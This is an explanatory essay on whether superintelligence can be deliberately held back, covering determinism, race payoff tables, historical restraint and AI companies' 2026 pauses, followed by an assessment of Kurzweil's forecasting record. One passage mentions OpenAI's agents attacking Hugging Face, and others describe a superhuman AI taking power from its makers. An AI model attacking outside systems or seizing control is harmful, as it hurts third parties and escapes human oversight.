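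## Could people choose not to build it?

AI companies keep adding staff and computing power because their managers decide to, so in principle those managers could decide otherwise. Technological determinism is the view that such decisions change little. On this view, technology develops by its own logic, and if one company or country doesn't take the next step, another soon will. If this is right, a superhuman networked intelligence could be inevitable in the strong sense that it would arrive whatever people chose.

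### The case that nobody can stop it

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known modern form in the 2000s. According to his "technological completion conjecture", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Like Kelly's claim about kinds of technology, the conjecture covers broad abilities such as flight, not particular products. Superhuman intelligence would presumably count as a basic capability, but a worldwide network with people inside it might not.

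Bostrom gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long researchers tried, or people might simply never develop it, even though research went on elsewhere. The second possibility is what is in dispute here, so the conjecture can't settle it. Bostrom also thought the order of inventions mattered, and in 2002 he proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. That would be pointless if people had no influence over which came first.

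The main historical evidence is simultaneous invention, which Kelly also relied on. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and four astronomers noticed sunspots at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions depend mainly on what a culture has already accumulated. If so, persuading one inventor to stop does little to prevent an invention.

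As with Kelly's examples, the list can't include inventions that nobody made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 with a calculation about apples. If 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, about 264 apples attract two or more hands, and about 368 attract none. Somebody may pick the untouched apples later, provided that people keep reaching. The inventors in the 1922 list were also free to try, with no ban on work such as calculus.

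The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a more qualified determinism in 1967. He thought technologies arrive in a rough order, because each needs the knowledge and manufacturing skill of an earlier stage. But he believed technology shaped society strongly only in a particular historical period, when capitalism had unleashed technical change and "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". On his account, better institutions could give people more control over technology.

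### How competition narrows choices

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested how technology could seem to have a logic of its own. Societies choose their technologies, but those that choose badly grow poorer or lose wars, and then either copy their rivals or lose influence. Over time, military and economic competition leaves mostly societies that adopted the more powerful technologies, even if nobody wants this result.

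Dafoe argued that determinism therefore works better over long periods and large areas than at small scales. A historian studying one laboratory will find arguments, accidents and decisions that could have gone differently, but after five centuries of warfare nearly every surviving state has guns.

Japan's history suggests that people can hold back a technology, but not under all conditions. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted gun-making for more than two centuries, while the country was mostly at peace and largely closed to foreigners. Historians disagree about how far the Japanese gave up guns. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

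Competition constrains some choices much more than others. A country that refuses to build railways may lose its next war as a result, but refusing to fluoridate its water carries no such risk. The pressure is strongest when a technology quickly brings wealth or power and rivals are close behind. It weakens if the rivals can agree to hold back and can check that everyone does. Vinge's claim that whoever holds back merely lets a competitor get there first is therefore true only under some conditions.

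### When does it pay to race?

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. If there is no disaster, both get 6 when they both hold back and 5 when they both race. A lone racer gets 10 and leaves the other with 0. Each racer also adds an independent 10% chance of a disaster, which gives both developers −10. A lone racer can then expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The full table, with A's payoff first, is:

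| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | −1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, −1 | 2.2, 2.2 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2.2 instead of the 6 they would each get if neither raced. The two fishing countries faced the same problem, which is called a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if racing is more dangerous. The next table gives A's payoffs, with everything else as before:

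| Chance of disaster added by each racer | If B holds back, A gets | If B races, A gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 by holding back, 8 by racing | −1 by holding back, 2.2 by racing |
| 25% | 6 by holding back, 5 by racing | −2.5 by holding back, −1.6 by racing |
| 40% | 6 by holding back, 2 by racing | −4 by holding back, −4.6 by racing |

At 25%, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 48% likely to hold back, and race otherwise. At 40%, A should hold back even if B races, because a second racer adds more danger than the prize is worth.

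People in the field disagree about which row describes their situation. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who wrote that the leading American companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denied that it is a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that the danger had become so great that a lab should stop even if no other lab did, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. thezvi didn't agree yet, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

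This disagreement is a problem because, if ten developers estimate the risk separately, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and the result affects everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016.

The size of the prize is also uncertain. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that a superhuman AI would take power from its makers instead of giving it to them, in which case the lone racer would not get the payoff of 10. In a debate about earlier races on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader claimed that America's lead in cars lasted from about 1900 to the 1960s and mattered in two world wars. Another replied that America led because its whole economy was stronger, not because it had won a technological race.

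Verification can change the outcome even at the 10% level. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, inspectors catch a cheat with probability v, and the other developer then starts racing too. Cheating is worth 2.15v + 8(1 − v), which is less than the 6 from holding back once v is above about 34%. Inspectors can therefore miss most cheats and still make cheating worse than holding back. But they have to catch a cheat before it builds a lead, and a secret project with a year's start may be impossible to catch up with.

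Aguirre would measure and cap the computing used to train and run AI. He thinks this is enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed putting outside evaluators inside each AI company with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Amodei runs Anthropic, which promised to do this whether or not other companies did. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that evaluators are not getting all the access that employees have, partly because the labs are protecting trade secrets.

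### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that people leave valuable technologies undeveloped more often than determinists suppose. Her examples include human cloning and biological weapons. AI Impacts has collected cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations."

Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys about twenty years later. Nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, but the United Nations declaration against it is not binding and the United States has no federal ban, so law can't fully explain the restraint. Most attempts to clone animals fail, which makes trying it with children appalling, and fertility clinics already give most would-be parents what they want. The restraint has lasted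 about thirty years, but it is a poor guide to AI, because a cloned baby wouldn't help a company or an army beat its rivals and AI could. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market when its chief executive published his latest case for slowing down.

Biological weapons are a closer match, because states did want an advantage over each other. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975. Generals already doubted their usefulness, since germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. The great powers also had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and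 killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the leak in 1992.

The treaty had no inspection system, so the Soviet programme shows what can happen when an agreement relies on trust. Even so, no country is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since the Second World War, which is a major success. Some parts of AI would be easier to monitor. A laboratory that grows anthrax can look like a vaccine factory, but a leading AI company needs huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city. But copying a finished model is easier than growing anthrax.

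Supersonic airliners failed for different reasons. Congress stopped funding an American model in 1971, partly because of cost and noise, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom. The Soviet Union's version carried passengers for only about seven months. The rival countries wanted prestige more than power, so they could give up without much harm. The restraint may not last. An American company flew a supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, and a few months later President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban. AI development could also stall if it cost more than customers would pay, and a cheaper design could then revive it.

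The closest precedent for recent events in AI is probably a pause in genetics research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. Regulators relaxed those rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The pause lasted only months, and the scientists came from a fairly small community, mostly in universities, when the biotechnology industry barely existed, whereas today's AI researchers work for companies whose value depends on the next model.

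### Delay or refusal?

None of these cases shows that people can refuse a technology forever, and no historical case could, because a refusal that has lasted thirty years may still fail later.

Suppose a worldwide ban on superintelligence has a 1% chance of breaking down each year. It is then 90% likely to last ten years, 61% likely to last fifty, and only 13% likely to last two hundred. This makes the completion conjecture hard to refute, because it sets no deadline and its defenders can count every restraint as a delay.

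A ban on AI might also become harder to enforce. If better methods kept cutting the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. Inspectors can find 100,000 chips in one place much more easily than 400. Methods would improve more slowly if the big companies stopped paying for research, but some would probably continue in universities and in secret.

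A delay can still do people a great deal of good or harm. From the late 1970s until the mid-2000s, an American safety rule largely blocked trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that Grace says kills half a million people a year. The rule was a response to an earlier trial in which some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever. Regulators eventually dropped it, but an effective vaccine could have saved many lives in the meantime.

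A delay can also change what gets built. Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make the models safer. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. Aguirre wants a longer but narrower ban. He would allow powerful AI tools and forbid only systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, until people know how to build them safely and decide together to do so.

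### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, though it didn't yet call for a slowdown. It said these tools were needed because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so even some of the people with the most influence over AI development felt unable to slow it alone.

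The companies then slowed down briefly. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, its September account. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the companies to do much more. In a letter that thezvi quotes, he reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that each had once promised to stop development if its safeguards fell behind.

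On 12 September, Amodei published his plan for a slower pace. Besides the evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits, and governments to seek a deal with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

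Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. On 29 September, six companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. In terms of the payoff table, it may help companies trust each other, but it does little to lower the payoff from cheating.

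Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for a law requiring risk assessments, testing, evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a power to hold back models whose abilities exceed their safeguards. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller-scale research continues, and the company will wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough by January. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

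A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before moving up to the next level of capability. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. They also say that the September pause was a real competitive disadvantage and that they don't know what their rivals are doing. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say what should happen to a company that breaks the rules.

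OpenAI and Anthropic each held back without a binding promise from their rivals. This refutes the simplest form of determinism, in which competition leaves companies no choice. But the delays were short. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, a year now brings 104 weeks of progress at the old rate. A complete six-week halt would reduce that to 92, and the actual delays didn't stop all progress.

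The companies also have their own reasons not to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the worry about rival states concerns whether people can stop. thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. If he wouldn't, competition is not his only reason for continuing.

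According to Common Dreams, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* mentions that the draft includes prison sentences of up to 20 years. Such a law would bind companies in America but not in China, so its supporters would still need a treaty.

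### Would slowing down make any difference?

The economist Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI progress would prevent an intelligence explosion. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that if AI can reach the threshold where it improves itself explosively, it will. Halving the speed of progress would only delay the date, say from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030, and preventing an explosion would require a complete halt. Smith thinks frightened governments and companies could slow progress, and is more optimistic about this than Vinge, but he rejects the idea that they could stop it altogether.

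His arithmetic is right if progress continues at a constant speed. But if each year's progress were 20% smaller than the last, all future progress would add up to five times the first year's. A threshold more than five years away at today's pace would never be reached, even though progress never stopped completely. Governments would have to keep tightening the limits for decades, though, which may be no easier politically than stopping.

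Amodei's speed limit also differs from halving the pace because it adds a fixed wait to each generation of models. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. If a generation takes 120 days to build, a 90-day wait stretches this to 210 days. If AI later cut the building time to one day, each generation would still take 91 days, so there could be only four a year instead of 365.

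So the wait would have the most effect just as an explosion was starting. It would prevent the ever-shorter doubling times that produce runaway growth, unless each generation also made a bigger jump than the last. But the older models could keep working on research during the wait, a company might disguise one large advance as several small ones, and a developer outside the law could ignore the limit. Anthropic's 14 days would still allow about 24 generations a year.

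Smith also objects that safety research couldn't keep up with an intelligence explosion, however long people had delayed it. By then, in Smith's view, the AI would do any useful research itself and decide its own aims. If so, a delay of a few years would give people those years but do little to make AI safer. Amodei thinks lessons from today's models will carry over to stronger ones. Nobody can test this directly yet, and the value of a delay depends more on whether those lessons carry over than on whether a complete halt is possible.

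### Who gains from calling it inevitable?

In a post on 22 November, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", but called it "lazy" to assume that it is inevitable and that safety is the only remaining problem. In a second post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership matters more than ever.

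Wang's two beliefs fit together less well than he suggests. If the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, as he claims, then only a deliberate decision can prevent superintelligence, and he didn't propose one. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang never suggested that Meta slow down or that the government force it to. Fithian proposed immediately halting the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China.

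Critics have long suspected that claims of inevitability serve the people who make them. A company that says someone will build superintelligence anyway has an excuse for building it, a pitch for investors and an argument against regulation. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel writes in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) that people have partly manufactured the "race-like dynamics", and he wants voters to take control away from the companies. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, objects that picturing AI as a coming god has narrowed the debate in Washington to a fight between people who want to delay its arrival and people who want to speed it up. He also thinks the needs of the investor Marc Andreessen have shaped one side's ideas.

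Arguments for slowing down can serve someone's interests too. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would keep out its competitors. Reed Albergotti of Semafor thinks a slower pace would help the labs financially, since each new model costs more than the last. Jensen Huang sees no need for a slowdown, but he also has a financial interest as the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. The economist Alex Tabarrok responds to charges like Sacks's by arguing that companies usually capture regulators quietly over many years, and that business loses influence when the public is paying close attention, as it is now.

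A company can profit from a claim and still be right, whether it is a chip-maker saying that nobody will stop or a lab saying that we need a slowdown. But a company's statement that it can't stop is weak evidence, because it may not want to. The pauses of 2026 are better evidence of what it can do. Repeating the claim may also help make it true. At the 25% level of risk in the payoff table, a developer should race if it thinks its rivals probably will, so executives who keep telling each other that the race can't be stopped give each other a reason to race.

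## How accurate have Kurzweil's predictions been?

Bostrom's completion conjecture sets no deadline, but Ray Kurzweil has predicted dates for hundreds of developments since the 1980s, and many of those dates have passed. By his own count, 86% of his predictions for 2009 were right, but volunteers who graded the same predictions found fewer than half as many right.

### What he predicted

Most of his forecasts come from four books:

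| Book | Some of its forecasts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) | A computer beats the world chess champion by 1998; portable computers connect to worldwide networks early in the next century | Both came true |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | Detailed pictures of life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099; a machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Mixed for 2009, mostly wrong for 2019 |
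| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | $1,000 buys about 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023 and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s; the singularity comes in 2045 | The 2023 figure was far too high |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | Human-level AI by 2029; life expectancy outruns ageing around 2030; the singularity still comes in 2045 | Not yet due |

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

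Only some of these forecasts follow from Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he writes that the price and capacity of information technology are predictable, but that nobody can foresee which company or technical standard will win. A forecast of cheaper computing therefore depends only on these trends continuing, but a forecast that most people will dictate their letters also depends on the software being accurate and on people preferring to talk rather than type. Forecasts about AI depend on somebody working out how to build it, and forecasts about medicine depend on treatments working in human bodies.

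The predictions in Kurzweil's 1990 book held up well. Fortune points out that his chess forecast was off by only a year, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He was also right about an online society, but others saw it coming too. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) gives him less credit for that forecast because by 1987 the French were already using almost three million home terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers on Minitel, a state-sponsored network.

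### How he graded himself

In October 2010, Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in the 1999 book. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86% figure combines the first two groups, which total 127. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two, which he thought was fair because he had made the book's predictions by decade.

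Other accounts give a total of 108, a count Kurzweil made before finishing his detailed analysis. Earlier in 2010, the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partly correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 just wrong. IEEE Spectrum works this out as 94.4% correct. When Kurzweil finished the analysis, he divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 147 predictions instead, and the number he called partly correct rose from 3 to 17.

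Kurzweil's score depends partly on how a grader divides a chapter of prose into separate predictions. For example, he wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer graded these as two statements, marking the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half marks for being right only that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

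Kurzweil also marked himself generously. He gave a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets as evidence that computers were commonly embedded in clothing. He marked "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" as correct, citing a forecast that one main type of these chips would have 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. He was more careful about the book's prediction that people would create most text by speaking, which he called partly correct because good dictation apps for phones had just come out.

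### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised the best-known independent assessments of Kurzweil's predictions. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and from a futurology forum on Reddit. Eighteen people signed up and nine finished. Each worked through the statements in a random order and rated them true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they couldn't decide.

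The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, for his predictions to come true. But the volunteers were not to give him the benefit of the doubt when his wording was ambiguous. They had to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. A second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, had nearly the same instructions. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019 and 34 new volunteers.

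| Grading | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The remaining judgements were "cannot decide" or, in Kurzweil's own grading, partly correct. The volunteers' percentages count individual judgements, so those who graded more statements had more influence. One of the nine graded all 172 statements and supplied almost a third of the judgements, but weighting the graders equally made little difference. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

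That seems fair for 2009, since these were ten-year forecasts and many were quite specific. It is harder to say how good 42% is, because the volunteers had no rival forecasts from 1999 to grade. They were also told not to mark down obvious predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the 1999 book as one of its five case studies.

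The 2019 results are much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the graders called 52% of the predictions plainly false and only 12% plainly true. They unanimously judged five false, all about virtual reality or touch at a distance, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that people could mistake them for someone in the room. They rated the prediction that a human underclass would still exist as the most accurate. Another reviewer counted just 7% of the predictions on Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as accurate, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the list and the grading rules were different.

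According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), many of the predictions that had failed for 2009 had come true by 2020, so Kurzweil was right about the direction and too optimistic about the pace. This is plausible, since his prediction that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare by 2009 described the war in Iraq poorly but fits the war in Ukraine much better. However, the claim rests on examples, because nobody seems to have regraded the whole 2009 list.

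If Kurzweil is usually about ten years early, his 1999 forecast for 2029 should come true around 2039. If things instead take twice as long as he expects, it should come true around 2059, sixty years after he made it. Both calculations assume that his forecast for AI is no better than his others.

### How wording changes the score

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote that in 2009 "cables are disappearing", and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" would communicate wirelessly over short distances. He marked this correct. He pointed to the spread of wireless devices and noted that he hadn't said cables would be completely gone by then.

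Armstrong graded ten of the book's paragraphs himself before he recruited any volunteers. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, he rates a prediction about cables "weakly true" because wireless technology had clearly spread, though his own office still seemed full of cables. A reader who replied to him marked the same prediction false because most mice, displays and printers still had wires.

All three knew roughly the same facts. The prediction is true if it means that cables are becoming less common, but false if it means that the listed devices normally work without them. Armstrong found five of his ten paragraphs true to some extent, while the reader put the score at 10% to 20%, mainly because he required every part of a prediction to be right. He added that grading each sentence separately would have given Kurzweil a higher score.

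Nobody can say which of these scores is correct, but they measure different things. Someone deciding in 1999 whether to invest in wireless keyboards would have wanted to know how many people would be using them in 2009, and a prediction that gives only the direction of change doesn't help much. Kurzweil's singularity prediction has the same problem. He could claim success if some people used brain implants to talk to an AI in 2045, even if most people's minds had barely changed.

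### Did computing become as cheap as he expected?

The cost of computing is the fairest test of Kurzweil's method, because his theory covers it best and it leaves little room for interpretation. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009. He marked this correct using a reasonable measure, the speed of graphics cards, which do many simple calculations at once. A card that could perform 0.9 trillion calculations a second cost about $500, and the rest of the computer cost about the same.

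The next step on his curve was much steeper. *Halfway to the Singularity* says that $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023, but that even the data in Kurzweil's 2024 book fall short by a factor of about 100.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card provides a separate check. It went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, or roughly $1,000 in 2005 dollars. Its peak speed is about 83 trillion calculations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers, which is about 1/120 of 10¹⁶. With the less precise 8-bit numbers that AI programs can often use, it reaches about 660 trillion, or about 1/15 of 10¹⁶. The claim therefore holds for ordinary arithmetic but overstates the shortfall for some AI work.

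Going from 10¹² in 2009 to 10¹⁶ in 2023 would have required the computing that a dollar buys to double about every 13 months. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing per dollar doubled only about every two and a half years. At that rate, it grows about 50-fold in fourteen years instead of 10,000-fold. Kurzweil was right that the growth would be exponential, but he greatly overestimated the rate.

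At the slower rate, $1,000 would buy about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2045. Kurzweil's figure for the mid-2040s is more than four billion times higher. *Halfway to the Singularity* reaches a similar result, and notes that the 2024 book still relies on the falling price of computing but no longer includes a forecast of how low it will go. A new kind of chip could make prices fall faster again, perhaps with AI's help, but the price data don't show this happening.

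The gap between forecast and reality depends on which machine is measured. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) assesses another of his forecasts, that a computer costing about $6,000 in today's money would do 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2019. It finds that an expensive Apple desktop was about 1,000 times too slow. But eight graphics cards at about $700 each would have been only a little over 200 times too slow.

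Supercomputers stayed closer to his schedule. He expected the fastest to reach 20 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second) by 2009, when the best reached only one or two. One critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that it was only a few years off, since IBM was already building such a machine, which started work in 2012. His prediction was about ten times too high for 2009, or about three years too early. Governments can also buy a faster supercomputer by spending more, so its speed is a weaker measure of the price of computing.

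### Medicine and nanotechnology

Kurzweil's medical forecasts have done worse. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years people would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. American life expectancy at birth rose by less than two years over that decade. He has explained that he meant the number of years a person has left, but for Americans aged 65 that number rose by only about one year.

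The 2024 book predicts the same thing, but later. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025) quotes the book's heading "Diligent People Will Achieve Longevity Escape Velocity by Around 2030". Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. The second forecast was made 23 years after the first, and its date is about 19 years later.

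Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 scientists would have demonstrated self-controlled machines built atom by atom, though not yet as a practical technology. He marked this partly correct, and added that building large objects this way would be a technology of the mid to late 2020s. As of late 2026, nobody is close to it. The new book nevertheless relies on nanobots, microscopic robots that would repair the body from inside. Sarosiek objects that ageing involves complex interactions between genes, the environment and the body's regulation, and that the book never satisfactorily explains why earlier forecasts failed.

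Kurzweil expected faster progress mainly because he thought biology had become an information technology once scientists could read the genome. Reading genes has become vastly cheaper. But extending life also depends on finding out which treatments work and are safe, and cheaper sequencing doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years.

### Where the 2029 forecast stands

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, which seemed far too early to most people in the field. By his own account, most of the experts at a Stanford meeting soon afterwards expected it to take about a century. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of poll respondents said computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. In 2010, IEEE Spectrum reported that researchers still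 considered his timeline highly unrealistic.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a sceptic and the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They staked $20,000 between them, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours in typed conversation with each of four candidates, one machine and three people, for 24 hours in all. To pass, the machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine has to do at least as well as two of the three people.

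In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego reported that a language model had passed a shorter version of the test. Nearly 300 people took part in five-minute conversations in which a judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the detailed instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

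This is a real achievement, but it doesn't settle the bet. A two-hour interview gives a model far more chances to contradict itself than a five-minute one, and Kapor's judges would know to look for contradictions. The gap between 73% and 36% also suggests that acting ability matters a lot. Newer models would probably do better, but there seems to be no public record of one passing under the full rules, and the bet stays open until the end of 2029.

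Kurzweil also predicts that AI will do more by 2029 than pass for a person. Sarosiek quotes an exchange from the 2024 book in which an imaginary sceptic asks whether Kurzweil expects a neural network powerful enough "to exceed all human capabilities by 2029", and Kurzweil replies, "Correct." A program can pass for human in conversation without being able to run a laboratory or do a plumber's job, so Kurzweil could win the bet and still be wrong about human-level AI. He could also lose the bet if a machine outthinks scientists but can't convincingly pretend to be an ordinary person.

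### Would the right date prove him right?

A prediction can come true for reasons the forecaster did not foresee. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote in 2019. Both predictions were wrong for that year, but they briefly came true in much of the world in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

He reasoned, roughly, that computers as powerful as the brain would become affordable to ordinary people, while scientists scanned the brain in enough detail to copy its methods. Together these would produce human-level AI by 2029. The computing turned out to be much more expensive than he expected, and brain scanning is even further behind. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

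Companies built today's language models differently, by training large neural networks on huge collections of text, and made up for the high price of chips by spending billions of dollars on them. Engineers took the idea of an artificial neuron from biology long ago, but they didn't need a map of the brain to build these models. If human-level AI arrives by 2029 in this way, Kurzweil will have got the date right even though two of his main assumptions were wrong.

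He still deserves considerable credit. At a time when many researchers had little faith in neural networks, he predicted that massively parallel ones would be in wide use by 2019. He also thought machines could acquire much of their knowledge by reading. Kapor doubted this because he thought people learn mainly from experience in the world, but the evidence from language models so far supports Kurzweil. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil's forecasts about software had generally done better than those about hardware and biology, even though his theory is mostly about hardware.

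A forecaster's failures should count as well as his most famous success, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. Suppose you give Kurzweil's method a 10% chance of being sound. A sound method has a 50% chance of getting the date of human-level AI right to within three years, while a worthless one that picks a year at random from the next hundred has a 7% chance. If human-level AI then arrives on time, the chance that the method is sound rises to about 44%. But the same method also produced his curve for the price of computing, which missed by a factor of 100. If a sound method had a 10% chance of missing by that much and a worthless one had a 50% chance, the miss lowers the figure to about 14%.

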